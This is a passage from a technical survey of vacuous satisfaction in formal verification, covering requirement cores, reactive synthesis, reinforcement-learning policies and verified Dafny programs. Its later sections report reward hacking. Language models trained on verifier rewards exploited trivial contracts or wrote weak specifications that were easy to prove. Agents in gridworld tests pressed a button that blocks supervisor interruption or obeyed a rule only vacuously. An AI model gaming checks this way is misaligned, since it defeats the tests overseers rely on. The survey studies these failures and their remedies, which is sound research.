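Ghassabani and colleagues' faster method reuses the model checker's existing proof. Such proofs usually rely on lemmas, which are extra facts the checker found along the way. The method discards the lemmas the proof doesn't need, then uses the solver to compute an unsatisfiable core of what remains. With the solver Z3, this added an average of 17 per cent to the running time. The cores were on average 21 per cent larger than the minimal ones, but in the worst case more than eight times as large. An equation in one of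 these cores may therefore be unnecessary. Checking whether it is can take a lot of computation, since Ghassabani and colleagues proved that deciding whether a core is minimal is as hard as model checking itself.

### When an assumption counts as necessary

A property may have more than one minimal core. Ghassabani and colleagues give an abstract example that also fits a car with a main brake and a backup brake, both working at the start. The property is that at least one brake always works. One assumption is that the main brake keeps working, and another is that the backup does. Either assumption is enough to prove the property, so each is a minimal core on its own. An engineer who saw only the first core might conclude that safety depends on the main brake and that the backup is irrelevant. A different solver might return the second core, which could lead the engineer to the opposite conclusion.

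An assumption is necessary only if removing it alone breaks the proof, which means it belongs to every minimal core. Neither brake assumption is necessary in this sense, but the proof fails if the engineer removes both. Someone who tested the assumptions one at a time and then dropped all those that seemed dispensable would therefore lose the guarantee. The proof depends on at least one of the two brakes lasting.

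Whether an assumption counts as necessary also depends on how the engineer divides up the model. If a single line states that both brakes keep working, the proof needs that line, even though assuming that one brake works would be enough. Anyone who calls an assumption necessary should therefore specify the other assumptions made with it and how finely the model separates them.

The toy detector has the same ambiguity. The property "s is at most 1" follows from the definition of a confidence score, but also from the network's three equations, which never produce a score above 0.7. A solver may return either core, and if it returns the equations, the property appears to depend on the network. The third check avoids this by removing the network, so it is worth running even when a core is available.

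To see how much cores vary in practice, Ghassabani and colleagues computed up to 13 for each model, using four solvers and several proof methods. For each pair of cores, they calculated the percentage of their combined equations that appeared in only one of the two. The average was 2.6 per cent, but the highest was 88 per cent. Some of this variation comes from surplus equations, because most of the cores were computed with the faster method. The researchers suspected that differing cores sometimes reveal fault tolerance, as with the two brakes, and sometimes redundant requirements.

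### Requirements that make each other vacuous

One requirement can make another vacuous without contradicting it. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) studies how to find such cases before a system is built. In its example, one requirement says that if a driver holds a button for more than five seconds, an assistance function must not stay off for more than ten seconds. Another says that nobody ever holds the button for more than three seconds. A system can satisfy both, so a consistency check passes. But every such system satisfies the first requirement only vacuously, and its assistance function may never turn on.

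They call a requirement vacuous in a set if the other requirements make it equivalent to a simpler one. Here the simpler requirement is "nobody holds the button for more than five seconds", which leaves out the assistance function.

To detect this, they treat each requirement as a forbidden sequence of events. In the example, the button stays pressed for more than five seconds, and then the function stays off for more than ten. They build an automaton for each requirement that tracks how much of its forbidden sequence has happened, and combine the automata into one. The tool then checks whether any run can reach the last stage before a violation. If none can, the requirement is vacuous. The example requirement is vacuous because the three-second rule stops every run before the button has been down for long enough.

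Post and colleagues tried the method on ten software components from Bosch car projects, with more than 200 requirements that had already passed a thorough manual review. They showed that eight components had no vacuous requirements. The tool ran out of memory on another component, which had only ten requirements but a combined automaton with more than 340,000 transitions.

The remaining component contained a real error. One of its 81 requirements was that regeneration must begin within a millisecond when the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the driver presses the brake. Another was that the pedal's value is "between 0 and 100". The formal version excluded 0 from this range, so the pedal could never be at 0 and the braking requirement never applied. More than 60 requirements stood between the two, which may be why the reviewers missed the conflict. Finding and correcting it took about half an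 hour. Post and colleagues think that manual reviews catch most errors of this kind, so one faulty component in ten is weak evidence of how common they are in a first draft.

Maoz and Shalom (2020) found in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* that vacuous elements are common in benchmark specifications written in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. Engineers use GR(1) to generate controllers automatically, which creates another way for an assumption to fail.

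### Controllers that win by breaking the assumptions

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes down what the environment will do (the assumptions) and what the controller must achieve (the guarantees). A program then constructs a controller that satisfies "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", treating the task as a game in which the environment may make any move the assumptions allow. Whether the assumptions hold may depend on what the controller does, in which case the controller can win by making them false instead of achieving the guarantees.

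*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises the owners that the team will win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player.

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, give a simple example with a robot that must keep patrolling two rooms connected by a door. The engineer makes two assumptions:

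- The door is open again and again, forever.
- The door never opens while the robot is standing just inside it.

Both assumptions are reasonable, and without the first one no controller could guarantee the patrol. But the robot can stay just inside the closed door. The door then can't open under the second assumption, so the first assumption fails and the robot no longer has to patrol. The synthesis algorithm can produce this behavior because it treats all ways of satisfying the "if ... then" as equally good.

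This also happens with real robots. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, built a forklift that carries cargo between stations. They assumed that the reading of its station sensor would not change while the forklift stood still, and that the forklift would eventually leave the station if it drove forwards. Sometimes the controller drove the forklift forwards on a station and, if it was still there at the next step, stopped it forever. The sensor reading then could not change, so the assumption about leaving the station failed.

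They found the cause by labelling each of the controller's transitions with the reason for including it. One of the reasons was to stop the environment from meeting an assumption. That controller had 80 states, but the final versions had about 3,000 each, too many to inspect by hand.

### Remedies

GR(1) synthesis already contains a partial remedy. Under its usual rules, the controller must keep its safety guarantees (that something bad never happens) for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system that must answer requests, assuming that requests never stop coming and that each new request waits until the last one has been granted. Under a plain "if ... then", the system can win by granting nothing, because requests then stop and the first assumption fails. The GR(1) rules exclude this strategy if the guarantee is that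 each request gets an answer at the next step, since the first missed answer is already a violation. They still allow it if the guarantee is only that an answer comes eventually, because no missed step violates that guarantee. The robot's patrol is also a guarantee without a deadline, so these rules do not stop the robot from blocking the door.

Another approach is to check the specification before building anything. According to *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), the environment should be able to satisfy an assumption whatever the system does. Klein and Pnueli (2010) introduced the term "well-separated" for environments that the system cannot force to violate their assumptions. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that tests for this. It removes the controller's safety guarantees and replaces its goal with an impossible one.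 If the controller can still win from a reachable state of the game, it must be forcing the environment to violate an assumption.

This is the second check from the neural-network example, applied to a game. The patrolling robot wins even with an impossible goal, by standing beside the closed door, so its specification is not well-separated. The tool can also reduce the assumptions to a core, which for the robot is the two statements about the door. If either were removed, the robot could not force a violation. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, applied such an analysis to 79 specifications and found that the problem was common.

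The engineer can then repair the assumptions, for example by allowing the door to stay closed while the robot is next to it. Ehlers and colleagues object that a specification may need many such exceptions, which can be hard to find. A well-separated specification may still assume something false. An early version of the forklift's specification assumed that turning would always clear the distance sensor's view. Inspecting the controller revealed no problem, but when the real forklift turned in the corner of a room, it faced another wall and stopped.

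Other researchers keep the specification and change the synthesis algorithm. Ehlers and colleagues' version produces cooperative controllers, which only reach states from which the environment can still meet its assumptions. The robot may wait by the door for a while, but it can't follow a plan that keeps the door shut forever. The worst-case complexity is no higher than for ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

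*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reached a similar result, also without raising the worst-case complexity. In its example, two robots move in a maze of six cells, and each robot has to keep visiting two corners. Slugs, a standard tool, produced a controller for one robot that waits for the other to pass, then drives into one of the other robot's corners and stays there. The paper's algorithm makes the robots take turns.

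They also show that adding another rule about what must happen on each run cannot achieve the same effect. Whether a controller leaves the environment free to meet its assumptions depends on what could have happened instead, which cannot be determined from a single run. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, later developed a method for synthesising "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where the specification would allow them to.

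A cooperative controller's guarantee is still conditional on assumptions, and the environment may break one even if the controller does nothing to cause it. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air-traffic controller synthesised on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the specification permits the controller to stop serving all of them. In the case of the Lego forklift, the sensor falsely detected a station, so the forklift stopped to drop its cargo, but the next reading showed no station. This broke the assumption that the reading stays constant while the forklift stands still, and the forklift went into an endless loop of stopping.

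Conner and colleagues therefore also examine the finished controller. They generated supervisors for robots whose actions can fail, such as a drone and a mobile manipulator, and compared ways of specifying when a failed action should be retried. Some specifications had a winning controller, but it entered a cycle from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their software searches each controller for such cycles and for deadlocks, and does not convert a controller into executable code if it confirms either problem. If a specification is not well-separated, the software only issues a warning, because the controller could break the assumptions but might not.

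## Learned policies that obey a rule by avoiding the situation it governs

A controller trained by trial and error can also learn to satisfy a rule by avoiding the situations it covers. Suppose a car maker trains a driving program in simulation and rewards it for every trip on which it follows the braking rule. The program might learn to brake for pedestrians, or it might learn to take the motorway, where it never meets any. Either way it follows the rule on every trip, but the motorway trips provide no evidence that it would brake for a pedestrian.

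In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) developed a way to measure this difference and applied it to small problems where the best possible behaviour can be calculated exactly.

### How a rule enters training

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy determines which action it takes in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. Bacchiani's episodes have a fixed length, so "always" means until the episode ends and "eventually" means before it ends.

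An engineer can use a temporal-logic rule in four ways:

- As a test. The engineer checks the policy against the rule after training, and the rule has no effect on what the agent learns.
- As a sparse reward. The agent receives a payment at the end of an episode if it satisfied the rule, and nothing otherwise.
- As a shaping signal. The agent also receives small rewards along the way for getting closer to satisfying the rule.
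- As a monitor. A separate program tracks the rule while the agent acts, and either tells the agent what it still has to do or blocks actions that would break the rule.

None of these uses distinguishes the two cars. For example, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) converts rules with time limits into rewards, and guarantees that any policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the rule with probability 1. A car that always takes the motorway could earn that maximum.

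### Two routes across a frozen lake

FrozenLake is a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal without falling into holes. Bacchiani labels two further squares "act" and "reset" and uses this rule:

*F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)*

The agent must reach the goal without entering a hole, and if it visits "act", it must visit "reset" afterwards. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through "act" and later "reset", while the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the rule and earn the same task reward.

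The substitution test from model checking tells them apart when applied to a single run. Replacing "reset" with "false" gives a stricter rule:

*F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act*

The route that avoids "act" also satisfies the stricter rule, so its success doesn't depend on "reset". The route through "act" breaks the stricter rule and satisfies the original only because it then goes to "reset". The grid and the original rule are the same for both routes, so whether the rule is satisfied vacuously here depends on the policy.

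### Measuring vacuity in a policy

A policy may behave differently from one episode to the next, so Bacchiani measures how often a part of the rule matters. The conditional vacuity of a policy π is:

*V(π) = 1 − Pr(the run breaks the stricter rule, given that it satisfies the original)*

Suppose 80 out of 100 runs satisfy the original rule, and "reset" was necessary in 20 of those 80. Then V is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Failed runs do not count, because otherwise a policy that kept falling into holes would appear to be using the clause. If no run succeeds, V is undefined.

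A policy with V = 1 never uses the clause, but it may have had no alternative. To check, Bacchiani calculates an environmental floor:

*V_min(η) = the lowest V(π) among all policies that satisfy the rule with probability at least η*

If a wall surrounded the "act" square, every policy would be vacuous and the floor, V_min(η), would be 1. On Bacchiani's map the floor is 0, because the route through "act" always succeeds. The difference V(π) − V_min(η) is therefore 1 for a policy that avoids "act", so its vacuity results from what the agent learned rather than from the environment.

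The floor takes no account of cost. A policy that uses the clause might take far longer to reach the goal, and it would be unsurprising if agents learned to avoid it. Bacchiani therefore also compares each policy with trained policies that perform about equally well. The matched-reference excess is:

*G_ref(π) = V(π) − the average V of the other policies in the matched set*

The matched set contains policies whose probability of satisfying the rule is within 0.02 of π's and whose task reward differs from π's by at most 5 per cent of the possible range. A positive excess means that π enters the situation the rule governs less often than the policies in the matched set do.

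### What the reward changed

Bacchiani trained FrozenLake agents with three rewards: the ordinary task reward, which does not depend on the rule; the sparse reward; and the sparse reward with shaping. There were 50 training runs for each reward, all with different random seeds. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected total reward after each action in each state. Training stopped when the table matched the exact optimum or the agent reached its episode limit.

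All three rewards led to the same task performance, and every policy satisfied the rule except one trained on the task reward. But the policies differed in how often they used the reset clause. The environment is deterministic, so each policy always follows one route and its V is either 0 or 1. The published averages therefore imply the counts in the second column.

| Reward | Policies that never used the reset clause | Mean excess | 95% interval |
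|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 28 of 49 | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 |
| Sparse | 44 of 50 | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 |
| Sparse with shaping | 24 of 50 | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Of the 149 successful policies, 96 avoided "act". A policy's excess is 1 if it avoided "act" or 0 if it visited it, minus the fraction of the other 148 policies that avoided it. This gives 1 − 95/148 = 0.358 for a policy that avoided "act" and 0 − 96/148 = −0.649 for one that visited it. With the sparse reward, 44 successful policies avoided "act" and 6 visited it, so the mean excess is (44 × 0.358 − 6 × 0.649) / 50 = 0.237.

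The sparse reward increased avoidance from 57 per cent of policies under the task reward to 88 per cent. This may be because an agent exploring at random often visits "act" and then misses "reset", which earns no reward, so early in training the routes that avoid "act" are rewarded more often. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, a second learning algorithm and different training settings, to check that the pattern did not depend on one configuration.

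The evidence that shaping reduces vacuity is weaker than it appears from the interval. The excess compares each policy with a pool that includes the sparse-reward policies, most of which avoid "act". If the pool excluded them, the mean excess for shaping would be only about −0.05. Avoidance was 48 per cent with shaping and 57 per cent with the task reward alone, a difference that could easily be chance with about 50 policies in each group.

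### Forced, convenient or learned

In the other environments, the reward often made no difference to whether a clause mattered. For Taxi, in which the agent collects and delivers a passenger, Bacchiani added a rule that if a maintenance warning comes on, the taxi must later visit a particular location. None of the policies triggered the warning, whichever reward they had trained on.

Bacchiani calls this "invariance" and advises engineers to treat it as a property of the environment. But this category accepts as evidence either a calculated floor or the same result from every trained policy. The evidence for Taxi is the uniform result, from five seeds per reward. All fifteen policies avoid the warning, but that doesn't prove the taxi couldn't trigger it and then make the required visit. Avoiding it may just be quicker. The category also includes a version of OfficeWorld, in which an agent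 delivers coffee and mail. A detour with no drawback lets every policy avoid some decorations there, though nothing forces them to.

In a simulated water tank, by contrast, the controller must keep the water level within limits, and after opening or closing the valve it must leave the valve in that position for a while. It cannot do this without switching the valve, so the rules about switching apply in every successful run. V was 0 for both the sparse and the shaped reward.

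The reward does not always explain which clauses of a rule a policy uses. In another version of OfficeWorld, the agent may collect the coffee and the mail in either order, and the rule has a separate clause for each order. Each clause went unused in roughly half the policies, and this share did not clearly differ between rewards.

Two larger grids show why V is meaningless without the success rate. On one, all 28 agents trained with shaping learned to satisfy the rule, but none of the 28 trained on the task reward or the 28 trained on the sparse reward did, even in checks with one million and two million episodes respectively. On the other, all 11 agents trained with shaping learned to satisfy the rule, and none trained on the task reward or the sparse reward did. V is undefined for agents that never succeed, because they have not learned the task.

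### Why deleting a clause and retraining can mislead

Bacchiani proves that the rule can have the same optimal policies with or without the reset clause, so an engineer who deletes the clause, retrains the agent and compares the policies may learn nothing about whether the clause influenced training.

Every run that satisfies the full rule (the "strong" rule) also satisfies the rule without the reset clause (the "weak" rule). If a policy satisfies the strong rule with probability 1, it therefore satisfies the weak rule with probability 1 too. Under the sparse reward, an agent's expected reward is the payment multiplied by its probability of satisfying the rule, so such a policy is optimal for both rules.

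The proof also covers Bacchiani's form of shaping. At each step, the agent receives the change in a number Φ, which measures how close it is to satisfying the rule. Over an episode of H steps these changes add up to:

*(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + ... + (Φ_H − Φ_{H−1}) = Φ_H − Φ₀*

All the intermediate values cancel. The average starting value Φ₀ does not depend on the policy, and the final value is *a* if the run satisfied the rule and a smaller number *b* if it did not. If R is the sparse payment and p is the probability of satisfying the rule, the expected total is:

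*Rp + ap + b(1 − p) − Φ₀ = (R + a − b)p + b − Φ₀*

Since R + a − b is positive, the total rises with p. This shaping therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and the argument for the sparse reward applies again. Other kinds of shaping may change the optimal policies.

In FrozenLake, both eight-move routes are optimal with or without the reset clause, so an agent's choice between them doesn't show whether the clause mattered. Even if the agent switches routes after the engineer deletes the clause, the change may be due to the random seed. The comparison is more informative if agents trained on the weak rule, which omits the clause, visit "act" and then skip "reset". That would suggest the clause had ruled out something they would otherwise do.

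The proof also helps explain the FrozenLake results. The sparse and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies, yet 44 of 50 agents avoided "act" under one and 24 of 50 under the other. The difference must come from the learning process, since neither reward scores one route higher than the other.

Many published rules are unsuitable for the deletion test even before anyone retrains an agent. Bacchiani examined 173 specifications, 149 from a project called DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines, and considered weakening each of their 4,526 parts in turn. Only 631 parts, or 14 per cent, passed a check of the formula's structure. Of the rest, 3,482 failed because weakening them gave the same formula as weakening another part, so no effect could be traced to one of them, and 1,297 failed because every successful run needs them, like "goal" in "eventually goal". Some parts failed for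 both reasons. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications, so the figures measure how often the deletion test is unsuitable, not how often published policies are vacuous.

A better experiment compares two rules that no policy can satisfy together. Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake agents to visit "act" and 50 to avoid it, giving both groups the same task reward. Every agent learned its rule. A statistical measure of the difference between the squares the two groups visited was 0.618, while differences between seeds alone would rarely exceed 0.026 (p = 0.0005). This confirms that the method can detect an influence when there is one, but it does not show that the reset clause had any influence, because the two rules required opposite behaviour from the start.

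### Systems too large to calculate exactly

Bacchiani found that equally successful policies differed according to their reward only in FrozenLake, and the "act" and "reset" squares are not part of the standard game. The method also relies on environments small enough to list every state. For a larger system, an engineer could still estimate V from sampled runs, but the floor and the matched set would become approximate too. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) also point out in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* that many policies can earn nearly the same reward while behaving differently, and an auditor may have to tell them apart.

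Engineers who test cars and aircraft with sampled runs have found that most of the runs can be vacuous. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) used a tool that searches for inputs that make a simulated automatic transmission break a rule. One rule required the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In 1,994 of 2,000 runs, the car never shifted into first gear while the rule applied, so only six runs tested it. For two other rules, 1,989 and 1,996 of 2,000 runs were vacuous, and for a fourth, 97 of 307 were.

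The rule with 1,996 vacuous runs also contained a mistake. In English, it required the car to exceed a speed of 80 within ten seconds *and* then keep its engine speed below 4,500. The formal version used "if ... then" instead of "and", so any car that starts below 80 satisfies it immediately.

Vacuity-aware falsification tries to avoid such wasted tests by searching first for inputs that trigger the rule and then for a violation. *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2018) describes results on a Toyota engine model. The rule was that the air-fuel mixture must settle within a second of an abrupt throttle change. Each attempt allowed 100 simulations. With a search method called simulated annealing, the standard approach found a violation in 9 of 50 attempts and the vacuity-aware version in 29. With random sampling, the numbers were 7 and 9.

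The researchers concluded that the hard part was pushing the mixture out of bounds after the throttle change. Reaching the trigger was probably not the main difficulty, because simulated annealing succeeded in just 4 of 50 attempts even when they allowed only inputs that trigger the rule, each with a single throttle pulse. Another tool, which tries extreme throttle positions first, succeeded in all 50 and needed six simulations on average.

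Another approach is to learn a small model from recorded runs and give it to a model checker. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) does this for an intrusion detector on a network router. The detector moves from "safe" through "warning" to "alert" as an attack develops. When a rule holds, the software also checks whether the model can reach the situation that triggers the rule, and reports "vacuously satisfied" if it cannot. In one model of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, the researchers checked six rules at three traffic levels. Of the 18 results, four were "violated", five were "satisfied" and nine were "vacuously satisfied", which would have counted as passes if the software had only the other two verdicts.

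A vacuous result can mean that the detector never gets into the situation a rule covers, or that the simulator never produced it. One rule covers heavy attack traffic while the detector is still in "safe", a combination that never occurred. An expert explained that attacks typically start small and grow, so the detector has already left "safe" by the time traffic is heavy. That is reassuring about typical attacks, but the detector's response to an attack that starts at full strength remains untested. The rule for leaving "alert" once an attack stops was vacuous at every traffic level, so the model contains no example of the detector recovering this way.

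### When avoidance is the right behaviour

Avoiding the situation a rule governs is sometimes the better behavior. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) lists rules for a self-driving car, one of which requires it to slow down if it is following another vehicle too closely. A car that always keeps its distance never triggers this rule, and it drives better than one that repeatedly gets too close and slows down. Another rule requires the wipers to be on in hazardous rain. The car can't control the weather, so if this rule is satisfied vacuously, the simulator probably never produced such rain.

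Sometimes the rule itself requires avoidance. In the Safe Interruptibility environment, pressing a button stops a supervisor from interrupting the agent, and the rule is to reach the goal without pressing it. Agents trained on the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs, while those trained on the sparse or shaped reward never pressed it. The latter satisfied the rule only half the time, which is the highest rate possible because the interruptions are random.

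Training agents to minimize V would therefore be a mistake. A car that earned extra reward for using the braking rule might seek out pedestrians to brake for. A car can also drive well and have a high V. If it meets a pedestrian on one trip in a thousand and always brakes, V is 0.999.

Avoidance is more worrying when a signal of danger triggers the rule, rather than the danger itself. A car that stays away from pedestrians is less likely to have an accident. But the braking rule applies only when the detector reports a pedestrian, so if the car maker trains the detector and the driving policy together, the car could also satisfy the rule by learning not to report pedestrians who are there.

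A policy that relies on avoiding a situation may also fail when it cannot avoid it. In the Absent Supervisor environment, the agent must stay off a punishable shortcut even when its supervisor is away, and it cannot control when that happens. All the agents trained on the task or sparse reward satisfied the rule in exactly half of the episodes. An agent that took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away would get this score if the supervisor was away half the time, and it would only ever satisfy the rule vacuously. The agents trained with shaping satisfied the rule in every episode.

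Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the situation governed by the rule to occur and, when two policies perform equally well, preferring the one that encounters that situation and obeys the rule. For a car that must brake for pedestrians, this means starting some simulated trips with a pedestrian already in the road, even if the policy would never have driven there on its own. Roadworks can divert a car from the motorway into a town centre, where it will have to brake for pedestrians whether or not it ever did so in training.

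## Specifications that a useless program can meet

Some specifications require nothing useful in any situation, unlike the braking rule, which applies whenever the car encounters a pedestrian. For example, if a braking program only has to return a force of at least zero, a program that always returns zero meets the specification, even with a pedestrian in the road.

Such specifications matter more now that language models write verified programs and often their specifications. Developers also train models by rewarding them when a verifier accepts their work, so a model can earn rewards by meeting or writing specifications that any program could satisfy.

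### Contracts for a sorting program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each procedure has a contract, in which "requires" introduces the precondition and "ensures" the postcondition. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets its contract and finishes on every permitted input. Suppose a program takes a list *a* and should return a sorted list *b*:

| Contract | Useless program that meets it |
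|---|---|
| ensures true | Return any list |
| requires false | Return any list, since no input is allowed |
| ensures *b* is sorted | Return the empty list |
| ensures *b* is sorted and contains the same items as *a* | None |

If a sorting specification requires the output to contain "the same items" as the input, it must also require the same number of copies of each. Otherwise, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. The contract "requires false" is as empty as the neural-network query with contradictory input conditions, but someone is likely to notice it in a larger program because calls to the procedure will fail verification.

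Weak contracts also make the rest of a program harder to verify. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when one procedure calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using the called procedure's contract, not its code. If the contract of a procedure that finds the largest item in a list requires only that the result be no smaller than any item, the caller cannot prove that the result is in the list.

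### Measuring the strength of a specification

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, give two conditions for comparing contracts. A contract with precondition P′ and postcondition Q′ is at least as strong as one with P and Q if:

*P → P′*

*P → (Q′ → Q)*

The first condition means that the new contract allows every input the old one allowed. The second means that, for those inputs, the old contract accepts every output the new one accepts. A stronger contract therefore has a weaker precondition, a stronger postcondition, or both. Adding "contains the same items" makes the sorting contract stronger, while adding "requires *a* is not empty" makes it weaker. Some contracts cannot be ranked. For example, neither "sorted" nor "contains the same items" implies the other, because the first alone accepts the empty list and the second alone accepts the unsorted original.

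Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, use a measure that needs no second contract. They call a contract strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To prove that a contract is weak, their tool searches for a different program that also meets it, and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. To prove that a contract is strong, the tool uses Dafny to prove that two calls with the same input must return the same output. Dafny uses only the contract to reason about a call, so this proof cannot rely on the code.

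One study of 3,910 verified procedures from two benchmarks found that 3,323 of them, or 85 per cent, had weak specifications. One procedure calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its contract was labelled strong in its benchmark, but requires only that the answer be at least zero. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

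A weak specification in this sense is not always a mistake. If a program sorts people by age, its user may not care about the order of two people who are both 40. A strong specification can be wrong. If a program is meant to sort numbers in ascending order, a contract that requires the same items in descending order is wrong, and so is one that requires the empty list, though each allows exactly one output for each input.

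Carefully engineered systems can have weak specifications too. Silva and colleagues cite a study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. IronFleet did so anyway, but when the researchers disabled the code responsible, it still passed verification.

### What acceptance rates leave out

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another team's method for generating Dafny programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the language model. On a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still proved some properties of these programs, such as termination. The example in the prompt also lacked a postcondition, which the researchers consider a plausible explanation, so the result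 may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

They also tested their own system, which requires at least one postcondition to refer to a separately written specification. On two sets of problems, 11 and 15 per cent of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests. These failures could be due to inadequate specifications, errors in the tests, or errors in the translation from Dafny to the final Rust programs.

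*VerusEval* checked programs and contracts that language models had written for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Of those that Verus accepted, only 42.3 per cent passed every check for triviality, behaviour on sample inputs and equivalence to a reference contract. In one example, a program should return a shortest list from a collection. The generated contract required the right length but not that the list come from the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. The 42.3 per cent figure may understate the quality of the contracts, because the equivalence check also flags a contract when the solver fails to find a proof that exists.

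### Training on the verifier's verdict

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to complete Dafny programs. Each task supplied a description, a contract and an empty procedure. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing if the model had changed the contract or turned off verification. On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 2.2 per cent of the maximum to a peak of 58.1 per cent, and ended at 53.9 per cent.

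Tan then looked at the model's answers to five of these tasks, recorded throughout training, and found that they had become short and repetitive. In a task about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0. In another, which asked for the remaining area of a farm, the model called the helper function that the contract used to calculate the answer.

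Only the cowbell contract is trivial. The farm contract determines the answer exactly, and the model's program is correct. But the program calls the helper, so it doesn't show that the model can work out the calculation, and the model received the same reward as it would have for working it out itself. Tan did not measure how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts, and five tasks are too few to estimate it.

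The ban on changing contracts could not prevent either shortcut because the model did not change the contracts. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes verifier integrity, which such bans protect, from specification adequacy, meaning whether the conditions for acceptance capture the intended task.

For the next experiments, Tan started with a wider set of 2,334 tasks. Another language model scored each one for difficulty, how well the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Filtering by these scores left 1,149 tasks. A new training run with one attempt per task ended at an average reward of 9.7 per cent. Tan then trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, which was allowed up to four attempts per task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. Training raised the share of held-out tasks it solved from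 5.4 to 31.1 per cent.

The 9.7 and 31.1 per cent in Tan's summary are the final scores of two different models, though the summary presents them as an improvement. The 9.7 per cent also includes partial credit for programs that only compiled. The extra attempts may have contributed little directly, because in a sample of the larger model's answers to held-out tasks, 87 of 90 successes came on the first attempt.

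The score fell from 53.9 to 9.7 per cent between two runs that used different task sets, and the filter removed easy tasks as well as defective ones. The fall therefore doesn't measure how much of the original score came from exploiting weak contracts.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

When a model writes the contract itself, it can choose one that is easy to prove. Yan and colleagues trained models to add contracts to existing Dafny programs. When they rewarded only compilation and verification, the share of programs that passed verification rose, but the share of contracts at least as strong as a reference contract kept falling. The model had learned to write trivial clauses and leave out those it could not prove.

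Yan and colleagues then added a reward for contracts that passed both conditions for being at least as strong as the reference. This stopped the decline but slightly lowered the verification rate. The reward also allowed contracts to improve on the reference. When they sampled 128 answers per program, the trained model produced at least one new and meaningful postcondition for about 8 per cent of the programs.

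Huang and colleagues instead reward a contract for rejecting wrong outputs. They run the existing program on sample inputs, then replace its outputs with ones it did not produce. For a sorting program given [3, 1, 2], the replacements might be [], [1, 2], [1, 1, 1] and [3, 2, 1]. The contract "*b* is sorted" rejects only the last of these, while the full sorting contract rejects all four.

A contract scores 0.05 if the model's answer contains readable Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, and another 0.30 if the program passes verification. The rest of the score is 0.50 times the fraction of wrong outputs the contract rejects. In the example, "sorted" would score 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625, and the full contract would score 1.

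Under this formula, "ensures true" would receive a reward of 0.50 although it rejects nothing, while a serious contract whose proof failed would receive only 0.20. Training could therefore push a model towards trivial contracts before it learned to prove better ones. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues give no reward for contracts such as "ensures true" or "requires false".

They tested the method on 232 longer programs adapted from programming contests, allowing eight attempts at each. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training raised the share of programs verified from 11.2 to 16.8 per cent, and the share of wrong outputs rejected from 21.4 to 27.0 per cent. Even after training, the contracts failed to reject most of the wrong outputs.

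The reward needed both the tests and verification. In an experiment with a smaller model, removing the tests reduced the share of wrong outputs rejected. Removing the reward for verification increased that share, but fewer programs passed verification than before reinforcement learning began. Tests alone are not enough because the contract "ensures false" rejects every correct output as well as every wrong one.

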